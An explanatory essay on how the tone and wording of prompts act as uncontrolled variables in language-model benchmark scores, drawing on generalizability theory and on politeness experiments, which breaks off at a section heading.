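# Tone and Wording as Uncontrolled Variables in AI Evaluations

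## What tone is and how it can distort a test score

A language model is an AI system that takes in text and produces text in reply. Researchers test how good a model is at arithmetic, law or medicine by sending it requests and scoring the replies. The prompt is the full text they send, including any instructions around the question, and every prompt has some tone. For example, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) includes a question about how much money Jake started with if he gave half to his brother, spent 5 dollars and had 10 dollars left. A neutral prompt contains only the question. A very polite one might begin with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a rude one with "If you're not completely clueless, answer this:".

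Jake had 30 dollars in all three cases, so a model should get the same score on an arithmetic test in all three, but it doesn't always. At the low end of the measured effects, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found no statistically significant effect of tone on accuracy for one Gemini model. At the high end, Dobariya and Kumar's larger follow-up, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), found a gap of more than twelve percentage points between the best and worst of seven tones for another Gemini model. People use such scores to choose between models, and a gap that large can easily exceed the difference between two competing models.

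### From question to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items. Several steps lie between an item and the published score.

The item first goes into a prompt template, which is fixed text with gaps for the question and its answer options. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the company's template for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each. The template opens with the command "Answer the following multiple choice question." It then requires the last line of the response to read "Answer: A", or whichever letter the model chooses. The question and options follow.

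The model receives the completed template and generates a response, which may include a lot of reasoning. A program then finds the chosen letter. If the response is a single letter, Artificial Analysis takes that letter. Otherwise its program searches for the prescribed last line and, if that fails, tries eight looser patterns in turn, such as "answer is B". It keeps the last match in case the model corrected itself. For open-ended answers, a judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) decides whether the response agrees with the official solution.

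Each attempt then earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the score is the average over all *k* attempts:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of the software that runs such tests, found that every program it examined performs this last step, combining scores on individual items into one score for the benchmark.

A request's tone comes from the template, or from the item itself if its author wrote it in a particular tone. Some evaluation software makes the template very easy to change. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes a system in which a separate component turns each item into a request, which keeps the prompting strategy separate from the data and the model. This is convenient, but it also means that two teams can send the model different requests while running what they both call the same benchmark.

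Tone can also distort a score later, when the answer is extracted from the model's output. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, gives no points for an answer outside the required format. Under that rule, a few models have scored below the 25% that random guessing would earn on four-option questions. If a model responds to an insult by apologizing and forgets the required last line, it may lose the mark even though it solved the problem correctly. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that without the extraction code and the model's outputs, outsiders can hardly tell formatting errors from wrong answers. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) concludes more generally that a score reflects the whole pipeline, and recommends reading it as a sentence ("this model, under these conditions, produced this result")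 instead of a bare number.

### Tone and its neighbours

Tone is the attitude towards the listener that a request conveys. This definition follows the literary critic I. A. Richards, whose *Practical Criticism* (1929) distinguishes four kinds of meaning in an utterance: its sense, the speaker's feeling about the subject, the tone, and the speaker's intention. Feeling and tone can easily differ. "This wretched tax has ruined me; could you kindly tell me its rate?" is bitter about the tax but polite to the listener. "Even you must know who wrote this glorious sonnet" expresses admiration for the sonnet but is rude to the listener.

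In computational linguistics, sentiment is the positive or negative emotional charge of a text, whatever the emotion is about. It is a poor stand-in for tone. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) wrote seven tone prefixes, which are sentences placed before an unchanged question to give it a tone, and ran them through VADER, a program that scores sentiment from −1 to +1. A neutral instruction scored 0, and a prefix that begins "Are you completely stupid?" scored −0.10. Few human readers would put those two so close together. Kumar and Dobariya treat the scores as a rough check on emotional charge that does not validate a prefix's politeness or register.

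Politeness is the part of tone that ranges from courteous to rude. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises the standard theory, by the linguists Brown and Levinson. In their account, people care about their "face", or public self-image, and a request threatens it by imposing on them. A speaker can ask bluntly, say something appreciative, play down the imposition or only hint. The appropriate choice depends on who has power over whom, how well the two people know each other and how much the speaker is asking for.

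A single word is a poor guide to tone. In *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) had people rate the politeness of requests between Wikipedia editors. Requests with "please" in the middle ("Could you please say more") were rated polite, while those that opened with it ("Please do not remove warnings") were rated less polite than average. Yet Dobariya and Kumar class "Please answer the following question:" as a polite prefix, so a researcher's label and a reader's impression may well differ. The standing instruction in their template also contains a "please" and accompanies every question, so even their rudest prompts mix polite and rude wording.

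Formality is how closely a text follows the conventions of official or public language. A request can be formal and rude, as in "You are hereby directed to state the sum, should that lie within your competence", or casual and polite, as in "hey, could you help me with this one? thanks!" Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, class formality and politeness as interpersonal styles, and sentiment and offence as affective styles. They also stress that styles vary together in real text, as impoliteness does with offence. An experimenter who tries to make a request ruder will often unintentionally change its emotional charge too, and perhaps its formality.

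Register is the broadest of these terms. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) follows corpus linguistics in defining it as a variety of language associated with a situation, including its purpose, audience and medium. The register of a research article differs from that of a chat between friends in vocabulary and grammar as much as in manner. A register usually brings a tone with it, though. Richards remarks that academic convention settles the tone of a scientific treatise, and convention similarly gives exam questions a brisk, impersonal tone. A prompt without a polite or rude prefix therefore still has the examiner's tone.

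### Prompt sensitivity

A wording is one of many ways to make the same request. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes when the wording changes but the task stays the same. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) uses the term especially for changes that seem minor or irrelevant.

Sensitivity to tone is one kind of prompt sensitivity. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews work on several others: sensitivity to prompt formatting, single-word choices, paraphrase, and the order of multiple-choice options. In the question about Jake's money, such changes could include typing "(A)" instead of "A)", writing "sibling" instead of "brother", asking what sum Jake had at the outset, or moving the correct answer from third place to first.

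Unlike brackets and most of these other features, tone carries meaning. A human candidate may do worse if the examiner insults them. On some tasks a model should react to tone, and one that does has arguably understood its prompt better than one that ignores it. For example, a reply to an angry customer should differ from a reply to a cheerful one. But tone should not affect the answer about Jake, who had 30 dollars however rudely anyone asks.

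Changing a prompt's tone without changing the task is also harder than it looks. The rude prefix that Kumar and Dobariya use tells the model not to "give any extra text", which is both rude and an instruction about the answer.

The construct is the ability or tendency that testers want to measure. In Jake's case it is skill at simple arithmetic problems, and the score is only evidence of that skill. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies ideas from psychological testing to language models, argues that a model's outputs reflect both the construct and the way a prompt presents a question, and sometimes only the presentation. How tone misleads the reader of a score depends on whether it stayed the same throughout the test or varied with the things being compared.

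### One tone for the whole test

Usually it stays the same. Somebody wrote the template once, in whatever manner came naturally, and every item goes out in that manner.

Suppose a company wants a model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. It tests model A on 1,000 questions with a curt template, and the model gets 820 right. But the patients write longer, apologetic messages, and in their tone the model would have got only 760 right. The company's figure of 82% is correct for curt requests but too high for patients, who will get 240 errors per thousand questions, a third more than the 180 the company expects. The company could not have detected this from its test, because every question used the same tone. Testing another thousand questions with the same template would only have made it more confident in the 82% figure.

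The obvious defence is that a benchmark exists to compare models, and that the comparison is fair as long as every model gets the same prompt. Artificial Analysis lists identical conditions for all models among its principles, and such conditions do rule out one kind of unfairness, a friendlier prompt for one model than for its rival. Whether they are enough depends on how the rival responds to tone. Add an invented model B to the example:

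| | Curt template | Patients' tone |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | 76% |
| Model B | 80% | 81% |

A leads by two points on the company's test, but B would lead by five with the company's actual patients. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of the wording differs between models. If both models had lost six points in the patients' tone, A would have kept its lead, and the choice of template would have affected only the level of the scores.

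Artificial Analysis reports that it validated the wording of its multiple-choice template with ablation studies (reruns with parts of the set-up changed or removed). It judges the wording clearer, and therefore fairer, than the other instructions it tried. That is a good reason to prefer it, but even a clear prompt has only one tone, and the people who use the model will write in many. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures describe performance under its own conditions and may not generalise to other uses.

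### A tone that differs between the things compared

A confound is something that varies together with what is being compared and could itself explain the difference in scores. Tone is a confound when, for example, one language version of a test is more polite than another.

Suppose translators turn an English benchmark into German. The English template is a bare command, while the German one follows local custom and includes "bitte" and the formal pronoun "Sie". A model scores 84% in English and 78% in German, but only 79% on a polite English version. If politeness lowers the score as much in German as in English, it accounts for five of the six points that might otherwise be blamed on the model's German, and the language accounts for one. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, conclude that the effects of politeness depend on the language and the model, so it is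 safer to test a curt German version as well.

The same thing can happen with groups of users. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that politeness varied with gender and between the communities around different programming languages, and that the users with the highest reputation on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, were less polite than those with the lowest. Suppose a model answers 90% of polite requests and 80% of curt ones correctly, whoever sends them. If 80% of requests are polite in one group of users and only 30% in another, the model will be right 88% of the time for the politer group (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80) and 83% for the curter one (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 80). The gap disappears when the groups are compared on polite requests alone or on curt requests alone. The curter group does get worse answers, but it would be a mistake to blame the subjects they ask about, or their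 dialect, and try to fix that.

Tone can distort a comparison of published scores even when each tester is consistent. If one laboratory tests its model with a courteous template and a second laboratory tests another model with a brusque one, tone changes along with the model and confounds the comparison. Readers often cannot check whether this has happened. Epoch AI sometimes obtains scores that differ from those other evaluators report for the same model and benchmark. It suspects differences in the settings, but finds the exact source hard to determine because the people who run benchmarks often do not report the prompt they used.

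## Why testing one wording supports only a narrow conclusion

If every tester published the exact prompt, readers could check whether two scores came from the same one. They still wouldn't know how either model does with any other prompt, which is usually what they care about. Psychologists met this difficulty decades ago, with word lists, exam questions and human examiners in the place of prompts. Their argument carries over to language models:

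1. People use a benchmark score to draw conclusions that reach beyond the exact wording of the prompt.
2. That wording was one of many that would have served equally well.
3. The differences between those wordings have nothing to do with the construct.
4. Scores vary with the wording all the same, and by different amounts for different models.
5. A test that uses one wording gives no estimate of how much they vary.

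So without further evidence, a score from one wording supports a conclusion only about that wording. Only experiments can establish the fourth premise, and it may hold for some benchmarks but not others.

### Where the premises come from

The first and last premises go back to the psychologist Herbert H. Clark's 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. An experimenter testing whether people read nouns faster than verbs has to pick some of each, and another experimenter would pick different ones. The fallacy is to allow for chance in the choice of people but treat the chosen words as fixed, as if they were all the nouns and verbs there are. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's point to a mathematics benchmark for language models. It describes the usual remedy, a statistical model that treats the language materials, like the people, as a source of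 random variation.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the fallacy with two titles for the same brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Almost any researcher would choose the second title, but an analysis that treats the words as fixed supports only the first. Similarly, a benchmark that tests one wording can support the claim "Model A beats model B when the prompt begins 'Answer the following multiple choice question'", but not the broader claim "Model A beats model B at science".

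In Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the mistake raised the false positive rate to at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Westfall and colleagues found that the problem gets worse as the number of participants grows. In their simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, a correct analysis shrank the standardized effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Benchmark items correspond to participants and wordings to stimuli, so the usual benchmark is like a study with hundreds of participants and one stimulus.

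The second premise is the starting point of generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote its central observation, that a score is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". A different examiner, day or set of questions would have been equally acceptable. Cronbach and colleagues call the set of all acceptable measurements a universe, and a person's average over them the universe score. Decision-makers want the universe score but treat the score they have as if it were that average.

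Investigators have to decide what belongs in the universe. Brennan (1992), in a teaching module also called *Generalizability Theory*, imagines one investigator who would accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater of essays, and another who is interested only in high school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but the two investigators are answering different questions. Similarly, one company might admit only courteous prompts, while another might admit insults. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, excludes any paraphrase that changes the construct, for example by adding a criterion, because it is a different instrument.

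The third premise uses a distinction from Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history test contains passages that poor readers can't follow, or too easy for others, as when a music student has already practised the piece set for sight-reading. Tone could have either effect. An insult might distract one model, and the template's brisk style might help another that trained on thousands of questions written that way. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which studies personality tests given to language models, similarly treats the shift in answers between equivalent prompts as an effect of the method.

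Messick stresses that irrelevant variance can be reliable, which makes it hard to notice. If a curt template lowers a model's score by six points today, it will lower it by about six points tomorrow. Kishore illustrates this with simulated data, in which language models rate requests written by learners of English. Repeated runs with the same prompt and model agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When Kishore also counted the choice of prompt and model as sources of error, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74.

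The psychologist Tal Yarkoni recommends assuming by default that a result holds only in situations very similar to the one observed. In *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, the statistician Andrew Gelman replies that even this can be too generous, because a pattern in a small sample may be an accident that doesn't hold in the observed situation either. The result of a test with one wording and few items may not hold for other wordings, and it may be an accident even for the wording tested.

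### The parts of a score

Generalizability theory splits each score into parts. For one model's answer to one item in one wording, the split is:

score = overall mean + model + wording + item + model×wording + model×item + remainder

The model part is how much better or worse the model is than the average model, over all acceptable wordings and items. The wording part is how much a wording helps or hurts every model alike, and the item part does the same for easy and hard questions. Model×wording is the interaction: how much more, or less, this wording helps this model than it helps the others. Model×item covers such things as a model's special weakness at questions about money. The remainder contains whatever is peculiar to one model, wording and item together, along with chance differences between runs. (A wording can also make one particular item harder for every model. That part is the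 same for all models, so it drops out of comparisons between them.)

Chance variation between responses can look like an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that an experimenter who generates one response per prompt may attribute differences to the prompt when they would also appear between two runs of the same prompt.

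Take models A and B again, which the company tested on questions about medicines. If the averages over all the questions are exact, their four scores split like this:

| | Overall mean | Model | Tone | Model×tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, curt | 79.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 | +1.75 | 82 |
| B, curt | 79.75 | +0.75 | +1.25 | −1.75 | 80 |
| A, patients' tone | 79.75 | −0.75 | −1.25 | −1.75 | 76 |
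| B, patients' tone | 79.75 | +0.75 | −1.25 | +1.75 | 81 |

Subtracting B's score from A's cancels the tone part, which is the same for both models (+1.25 in the curt test). The model parts contribute −1.5 to the difference in either tone. The interaction contributes +3.5 in the curt test, so A leads by 2 points, and −3.5 in the patients' tone, so A trails by 5. Averaged over the two tones, B is the better model by 1.5 points. The company can't see this from the curt scores of 82 and 80, because testing one wording gives it only the sum of the model part and the interaction.

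### Why more items cannot replace more wordings

With many models, wordings and items, the size of each part can be expressed as a variance component, the square of its typical spread. The reliability coefficient then gives the fraction of the variance in measured differences between models that lasting differences account for:

reliability = M / (M + MW/n_w + MI/n_i + R/(n_w × n_i))

M is the variance between models, MW is the model×wording variance, MI is the model×item variance, and R is the remaining variance. The test uses n_w wordings and n_i items, and every model answers every item in every wording. A coefficient of 1 means another test with new wordings and items would rank the models identically, and a coefficient near 0 means the ranking mostly reflects which wordings and items happened to be chosen.

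In an invented example where a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one 0, the variances are 9 for models, 4 for model×wording, 400 for model×item and 1,200 for the remainder. The models then typically differ from their average by 3 points (the square root of 9), and a wording typically moves a model by 2 points relative to the others.

| Items | Wordings | Requests per model | Calculation | Reliability |
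|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 9 / (9 + 4 + 1 + 3) = 9/17 | 0.53 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 9 / (9 + 4 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 9/13.4 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 9 / (9 + 0.4 + 1 + 0.3) = 9/10.7 | 0.84 |

The last two tests are the same size. Their results differ because of the 4, which only a larger n_w can reduce. If a curt template gives model A an undeserved 1.75 points on average, it does so across the first 400 items and the next 3,600 alike, so adding items doesn't reduce the bias. Even with unlimited items, one wording can't exceed 9/13, or 0.69, whereas three wordings on the original 400 items reach 0.73.

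A tester can also use more wordings without sending more requests. If the tester spreads ten wordings over the 400 items, 40 items to each, and sends every model the same combinations, the coefficient is 9 / (9 + 0.4 + 1 + 3), or 0.67. Testing 4,000 items in one wording gives the same coefficient but takes ten times as many requests. The number of items also matters, because with 400 of them the coefficient cannot exceed 0.90, however many wordings the tester uses.

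Extra items do shrink the error bar. With 4,000 items and one wording, a tester who calculates the standard error of the difference between two models from the items alone gets 0.9 points. The true figure is 3.0 points when the choice of wording is included as a source of error. With the smaller figure, a three-point gap between the models looks like more than three standard errors, which most researchers would consider strong evidence, but it is really about one. Many testers don't calculate an error bar at all. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

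The variances are invented to show the arithmetic, and real ones may be smaller or larger. If the model×wording variance were zero, one wording would rank the models as well as ten, apart from chance variation that repeated runs could average out. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) applied the same formula to a measure of evaluation awareness, and adding wordings again helped far more than adding items.

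Reliability also depends on which models are compared. Among closely matched models, the variance between them might be 1 instead of 9, and the test with 400 items and one wording would have a reliability of 1/9, or 0.11. Leading models often have similar scores on older benchmarks, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn that the choice of prompt there may matter as much as the gap between two models.

The theory also assumes a random sample of wordings, which is a harder problem because nobody has a list of all acceptable prompts to draw from. Noël concedes that he designed his 36 prompt pairs rather than sampling them at random, but he notes that published results from two other groups, which chose their own prompts, fall within the range of his own. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) likewise treats three prompting strategies as a sample of the strategies in common use. If a tester writes ten versions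 of the same curt command, the coefficient describes only how well the ranking holds for curt commands. Any advantage a model has with curt commands in general will count as part of its ability and raise the coefficient. Kishore built the same flaw into his simulated ratings, where every model gave extra credit for length and the reliability figures did not reveal this bias.

The coefficient above also applies only to rankings. For a claim about a level, such as "this model gets 82% right", effects that cancel out when models are compared count as error. Brennan calculates that an invented writing test with three essay questions and two raters has a reliability of 0.74 for comparing people and 0.68 for judging their level.

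### Objections

The first objection is that the comparison is fair because every model gets the same prompt, so the wording affects them all equally. The ranking does hold if differences in how wording affects the models' scores are small compared with the gap between those scores, but a tester who uses only one wording can't check whether they are.

A trend over time has the same weakness. Suppose last year's model scored 70% with a curt template and would have scored 76% with a polite one, and this year's model scores 78% with either. Measured progress is then eight points with the curt template but only two with the polite one. The six-point difference is a real improvement in handling curt requests, but a reader of the benchmark would probably mistake it for an improvement in arithmetic. The objection doesn't help with an absolute score or a pass threshold, because there is no second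 model whose score could cancel out the effect of wording. If the company requires 80% before it will deploy a model, A passes the curt test even though it would score below 80% with the company's patients.

Generalizability theory allows a tester to treat the template as a fixed part of the test, but this narrows what the results can show. In Brennan's example, a second investigator always uses the same three essay questions. His reliability rises from 0.74 to 0.88 because the effect of those questions on each person now counts as part of what he measures, but he can draw no conclusion about how people would do with other questions. With a fixed template, all four kinds of claim can still be made, provided that each names the template, as in "82% with this prompt" or "ahead of B with this prompt".

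Another objection is that the third premise is false, because tone carries information and a model may be right to change its answer in response. Someone who writes abruptly because they are in a hurry needs a short reply with the essential point first, and someone who writes in the clipped manner of a specialist needs fewer definitions. A pharmacist who ignored such signals would be bad at the job, and it seems odd to mark a model down for responding to them.

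I. A. Richards's distinction between tone and sense helps in judging whether a model should answer two wordings differently. "My son has just swallowed six of these tablets" reports an emergency in any tone, so a model that answers it differently from a routine question is responding to the facts. "Hurry up, I haven't got all day" adds no fact about the tablets. A scorer can ask what a competent expert would change after noticing the tone if the facts stayed the same. The expert would usually change the reply's length, order and warmth, but not the maximum safe dose. The scorer can then accept tone-driven changes in length, order and warmth, and separately mark a changed dose as an error.

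Some cases will be disputed. A specialist's manner is weak evidence that the writer can safely handle a more technical answer, and reasonable people may disagree about how much a model should rely on it. Messick calls the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers adopted as a standard. He also notes that reading skill, which is irrelevant to a test of subject knowledge, becomes relevant if the test is meant to predict success in a job that requires reading. Similarly, coping with anxious and long-winded messages is irrelevant to pharmacology but highly relevant to answering patients.

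Where the objection succeeds, though, it makes a single-tone test look worse. If responding well to different tones is part of the construct, a test in one tone leaves part of the construct out, a fault Messick calls construct underrepresentation. The objection is instead a reason not to average over tones as if their differences were noise. A level, ranking, trend or threshold can describe results in the tone the tester used, and the tester should report other tones separately, with a scoring guide that fits each.

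The last objection is that only the best prompt matters, because users learn what works. People who use a model every day do learn this, and a company can put a carefully tuned instruction in front of every customer's message. On this view, a low score from a clumsy prompt reflects the tester's poor prompting, not the model's ability.

Some users learn, but a patient who writes once about a new medicine gets no practice and may never find out that the answer was wrong. The objection also doesn't justify testing one wording unless someone has already searched for the best one. It conflicts with the fairness defence too, because the best prompt for A may not be the best for B (in the example, A does better with the curt prompt and B with the patients' prompt). A fair ranking of best cases would therefore give each model its own prompt, after an equally thorough search for each. Measuring a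 trend in best cases would require the same for the old and new models.

If a model reaches a threshold with one wording, and the result isn't due to luck, that is enough to show that it has the ability. A failure with one wording shows much less, because another wording might have succeeded.

### Average, best and worst case

The dispute about the best prompt is partly a dispute about what to measure. From the same four scores, models A and B come out as follows:

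| | Average of the two tones | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 79% | 82% | 76% |
| Model B | 80.5% | 81% | 80% |

A leads by one point in the best case, but B leads by 1.5 points on average and by four in the worst case.

Average performance is the right measure for predicting how many errors a population of users will meet, but each tone must be weighted by how often those users write in it. The table weights both tones equally, which suits a company whose users split evenly between them. If 80% of requests come in the patients' tone, the averages are 77.2% for A and 80.8% for B. The best case matters when someone will put effort into the prompt, such as a developer tuning a product or an attacker trying to extract something harmful. The worst case matters when a single bad answer can do serious harm and the operator can't control how people write.

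Apart from chance, the best-case score is at least as high as the score from any one wording, the worst-case score is at least as low, and the average could be higher or lower. The best and worst cases also depend on how many wordings the tester tries. If wordings move a model's true score by a typical 2 points in a bell-shaped pattern, the best of two will be about 1.1 points above the model's average and the best of ten about 3.1 points above it. A laboratory that tries more prompts and reports the best score will therefore make the same model look better. Chance raises the best score further, because the wording that scored highest was often also lucky. A tester can remove the effect of luck by choosing the wording on one set of items and measuring its score on another.

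## Experiments that add a polite or rude sentence to a fixed question

The examples so far used invented numbers. To measure how much tone changes a score, most researchers put prefixes that differ in tone before the same question and check whether the model still answers it correctly.

The model receives every question in every tone, so no tone gets easier questions than another. The difference between two tones' scores depends only on the questions that the model gets right in one tone and wrong in the other. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right after a polite prefix and 83 after a rude one. Perhaps three questions went from wrong to right and nothing else changed, or perhaps 13 went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. In the second case, the rude prefix changed which questions the model got wrong much more than it changed how many.

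### Early experiments

One of the first experiments put the extra sentence after the prompt. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven emotional sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", and tested them with six models on 45 tasks. They called the method EmotionPrompt and reported relative gains of 8% on the Instruction Induction tasks and 115% on the BIG-Bench tasks.

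Both figures are for the best of the eleven sentences. Averaged over all eleven, the score on Instruction Induction rose from 51.65 to 51.98 without worked examples in the prompt, and by about two points with them. On BIG-Bench, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, the average rose from 10.16 to 10.61. The 115% works out as the mean of a 17% gain over the ordinary prompts and a 213% gain over prompts generated by a program, which scored only 2.39 to begin with.

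Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested newer models by putting short sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before unchanged questions from six benchmarks. Most scores hardly moved. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, a DeepSeek model scored 94.97% with no prefix and between 94.62% and 95.42% with the emotional prefixes. Stronger wording ("extremely angry" instead of "angry") made little further difference on medical questions. Scores shifted most on questions about everyday social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

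In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study of politeness itself. They rewrote the whole instruction around a fixed question at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. The politest English version begins "Could you please answer the question below?" The rudest calls the model "you scum bag" and threatens it to keep it from giving reasons. Native speakers ranked the eight versions, and their average rankings matched the intended order in all three languages, although two of the polite English versions nearly tied.

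The models answered more than 5,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took all three tests, and each test was also given to a model specific to that language.

| Language | Model | Politest (level 8) | Best score (level) | Rudest (level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 (8) | 51.9 |
| English | GPT-4 | 75.8 | 79.1 (4) | 76.5 |
| English | Llama 2 70B | 55.1 | 55.3 (7) | 28.4 |
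| Chinese | GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 23.4 (5) | 19.6 |
| Chinese | GPT-4 | 29.7 | 30.6 (4) | 29.9 |
| Chinese | ChatGLM3 | 20.6 | 21.5 (6) | 20.7 |
| Japanese | GPT-3.5 | 50.0 | 52.0 (2) | 44.8 |
| Japanese | GPT-4 | 72.0 | 73.6 (4) | 71.2 |
| Japanese | Swallow 70B | 38.2 | 39.3 (6) | 33.3 |

(The Chinese scores are low partly because the scoring tool counted only some of the questions, so a perfect score would be below 100.)

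The rudest version gave the lowest of the eight scores in six of the nine rows. The worst case is Llama 2, whose score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Its base model, the same model before it was trained as a chat assistant, still scored 51.2 with the rudest version, so the drop came with the chat training. Refusals, which count as wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, may explain part of the drop. In another of Yin and colleagues' tests, the chat model often refused to answer when insulted.

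The other test measured stereotypes, and there too refusals could make a model look better than it was. The models judged pairs of sentences that differed only in a word such as "old" or "young", and a pair counted as biased if the two judgments differed. GPT-3.5's figure for gender bias was 45.5% with a moderately polite English prompt and 25.6% with the rudest one. But with the rudest prompt, the model often refused to judge either sentence, and two refusals counted as agreement, so refusals could lower the score without any reduction in bias.

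Apart from the rudest level, the scores don't follow politeness closely. GPT-4's English scores at the two extremes differ by less than a point, but its scores at levels 4 and 3 differ by more than five points (79.1 and 73.9). With 5,700 questions, that gap is too large to put down to chance. Level 4 begins "Answer the question down below", and level 3 "You are required to answer the question down below". Each level had only one wording, so nobody can tell whether the extra rudeness or something else about the sentence caused the drop. Yin and colleagues conclude that impolite prompts often do harm, that very polite ones don't reliably help, and that the best level depends on the language.

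### Fifty questions, twice

In October 2025 Dobariya and Kumar reported the opposite for a newer model. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research feature write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, together with the answers. (The question about Jake's money is one of them.) OpenAI's GPT-4o answered all 50 in five tones, ten times over. In February 2026 they ran the same questions again. These are the average scores, in per cent:

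| | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 report | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| February 2026 rerun | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first test, the score rose with each step towards rudeness, and eight of the ten differences between pairs of tones were statistically significant. *Fortune* magazine soon covered the result in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*. The steady rise did not recur in the rerun. The gap between very rude and very polite shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, and the neutral prompt, previously in the middle, scored lowest.

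The first result was weaker than its p-values suggest. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if tone had no effect.) With 50 questions, each is worth two points, so a four-point gap is two questions. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, counts only the questions whose outcome changed. If tone makes no difference, each change is as likely to favour one tone as the other.

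In a single run, the clearest way to get a four-point gap is for exactly two questions to change, both in favour of rudeness. Two coins both come up heads with probability 1/4. Doubling that, to allow for an equally lopsided result in favour of politeness, gives p = 0.5. If more questions changed and some went the other way, the evidence is weaker still:

| Questions favouring rude | Questions favouring polite | Gap on 50 questions | Exact McNemar p |
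|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 points | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 points | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 points | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 points | 0.03 |

Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05. A single run of 50 questions can't reach that unless at least six answers switch between right and wrong, and if only six switch, they must all switch in the same direction.

Dobariya and Kumar got p-values of 0.0001 and lower because they used paired t-tests on the scores of the ten runs, which account only for how much the scores vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model never varies, and tone affects its answers to only two of the 50 questions, which it gets right when the prompt is rude and wrong when it is polite. Every run will show a gap of exactly four points. Ten runs leave no doubt that the gap is real for those 50 questions, but even a thousand runs wouldn't show whether it holds for others. Treating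 the p-values as evidence about other questions is the fallacy that Clark described, with exam questions in place of nouns and verbs.

The gap is much less certain when the calculation is over questions instead of runs. If two questions account for the whole gap, the estimate for new questions of the same kind is still four points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 9.6. The actual interval might be narrower or wider, because the published averages don't show whether a few questions changed completely or many changed a little.

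The two rounds of t-tests contradict each other. In the first, the neutral prompt beat the very polite one by 1.4 points (p = 0.0024). In the second, the very polite prompt beat the neutral one by 1.8 points (p = 0.023). Both results may accurately describe how GPT-4o handled those 50 questions at the time. OpenAI may have changed the model served as GPT-4o between the rounds, or the rounds may have used different settings. Either way, a user who started writing rude prompts because of the first result would have gained almost nothing by the time of the second.

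The rerun also included three other models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 84% with the neutral prompt and 92% with the very rude one. It gave the same results in all ten runs, so a t-test on the runs was impossible. The eight-point difference amounts to four questions, for which McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.125. Gemini 2.5 Flash never scored below 97%, and OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano never scored below 99%, so the questions were too easy to show much about how tone affects either model.

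### Tests with hundreds of questions

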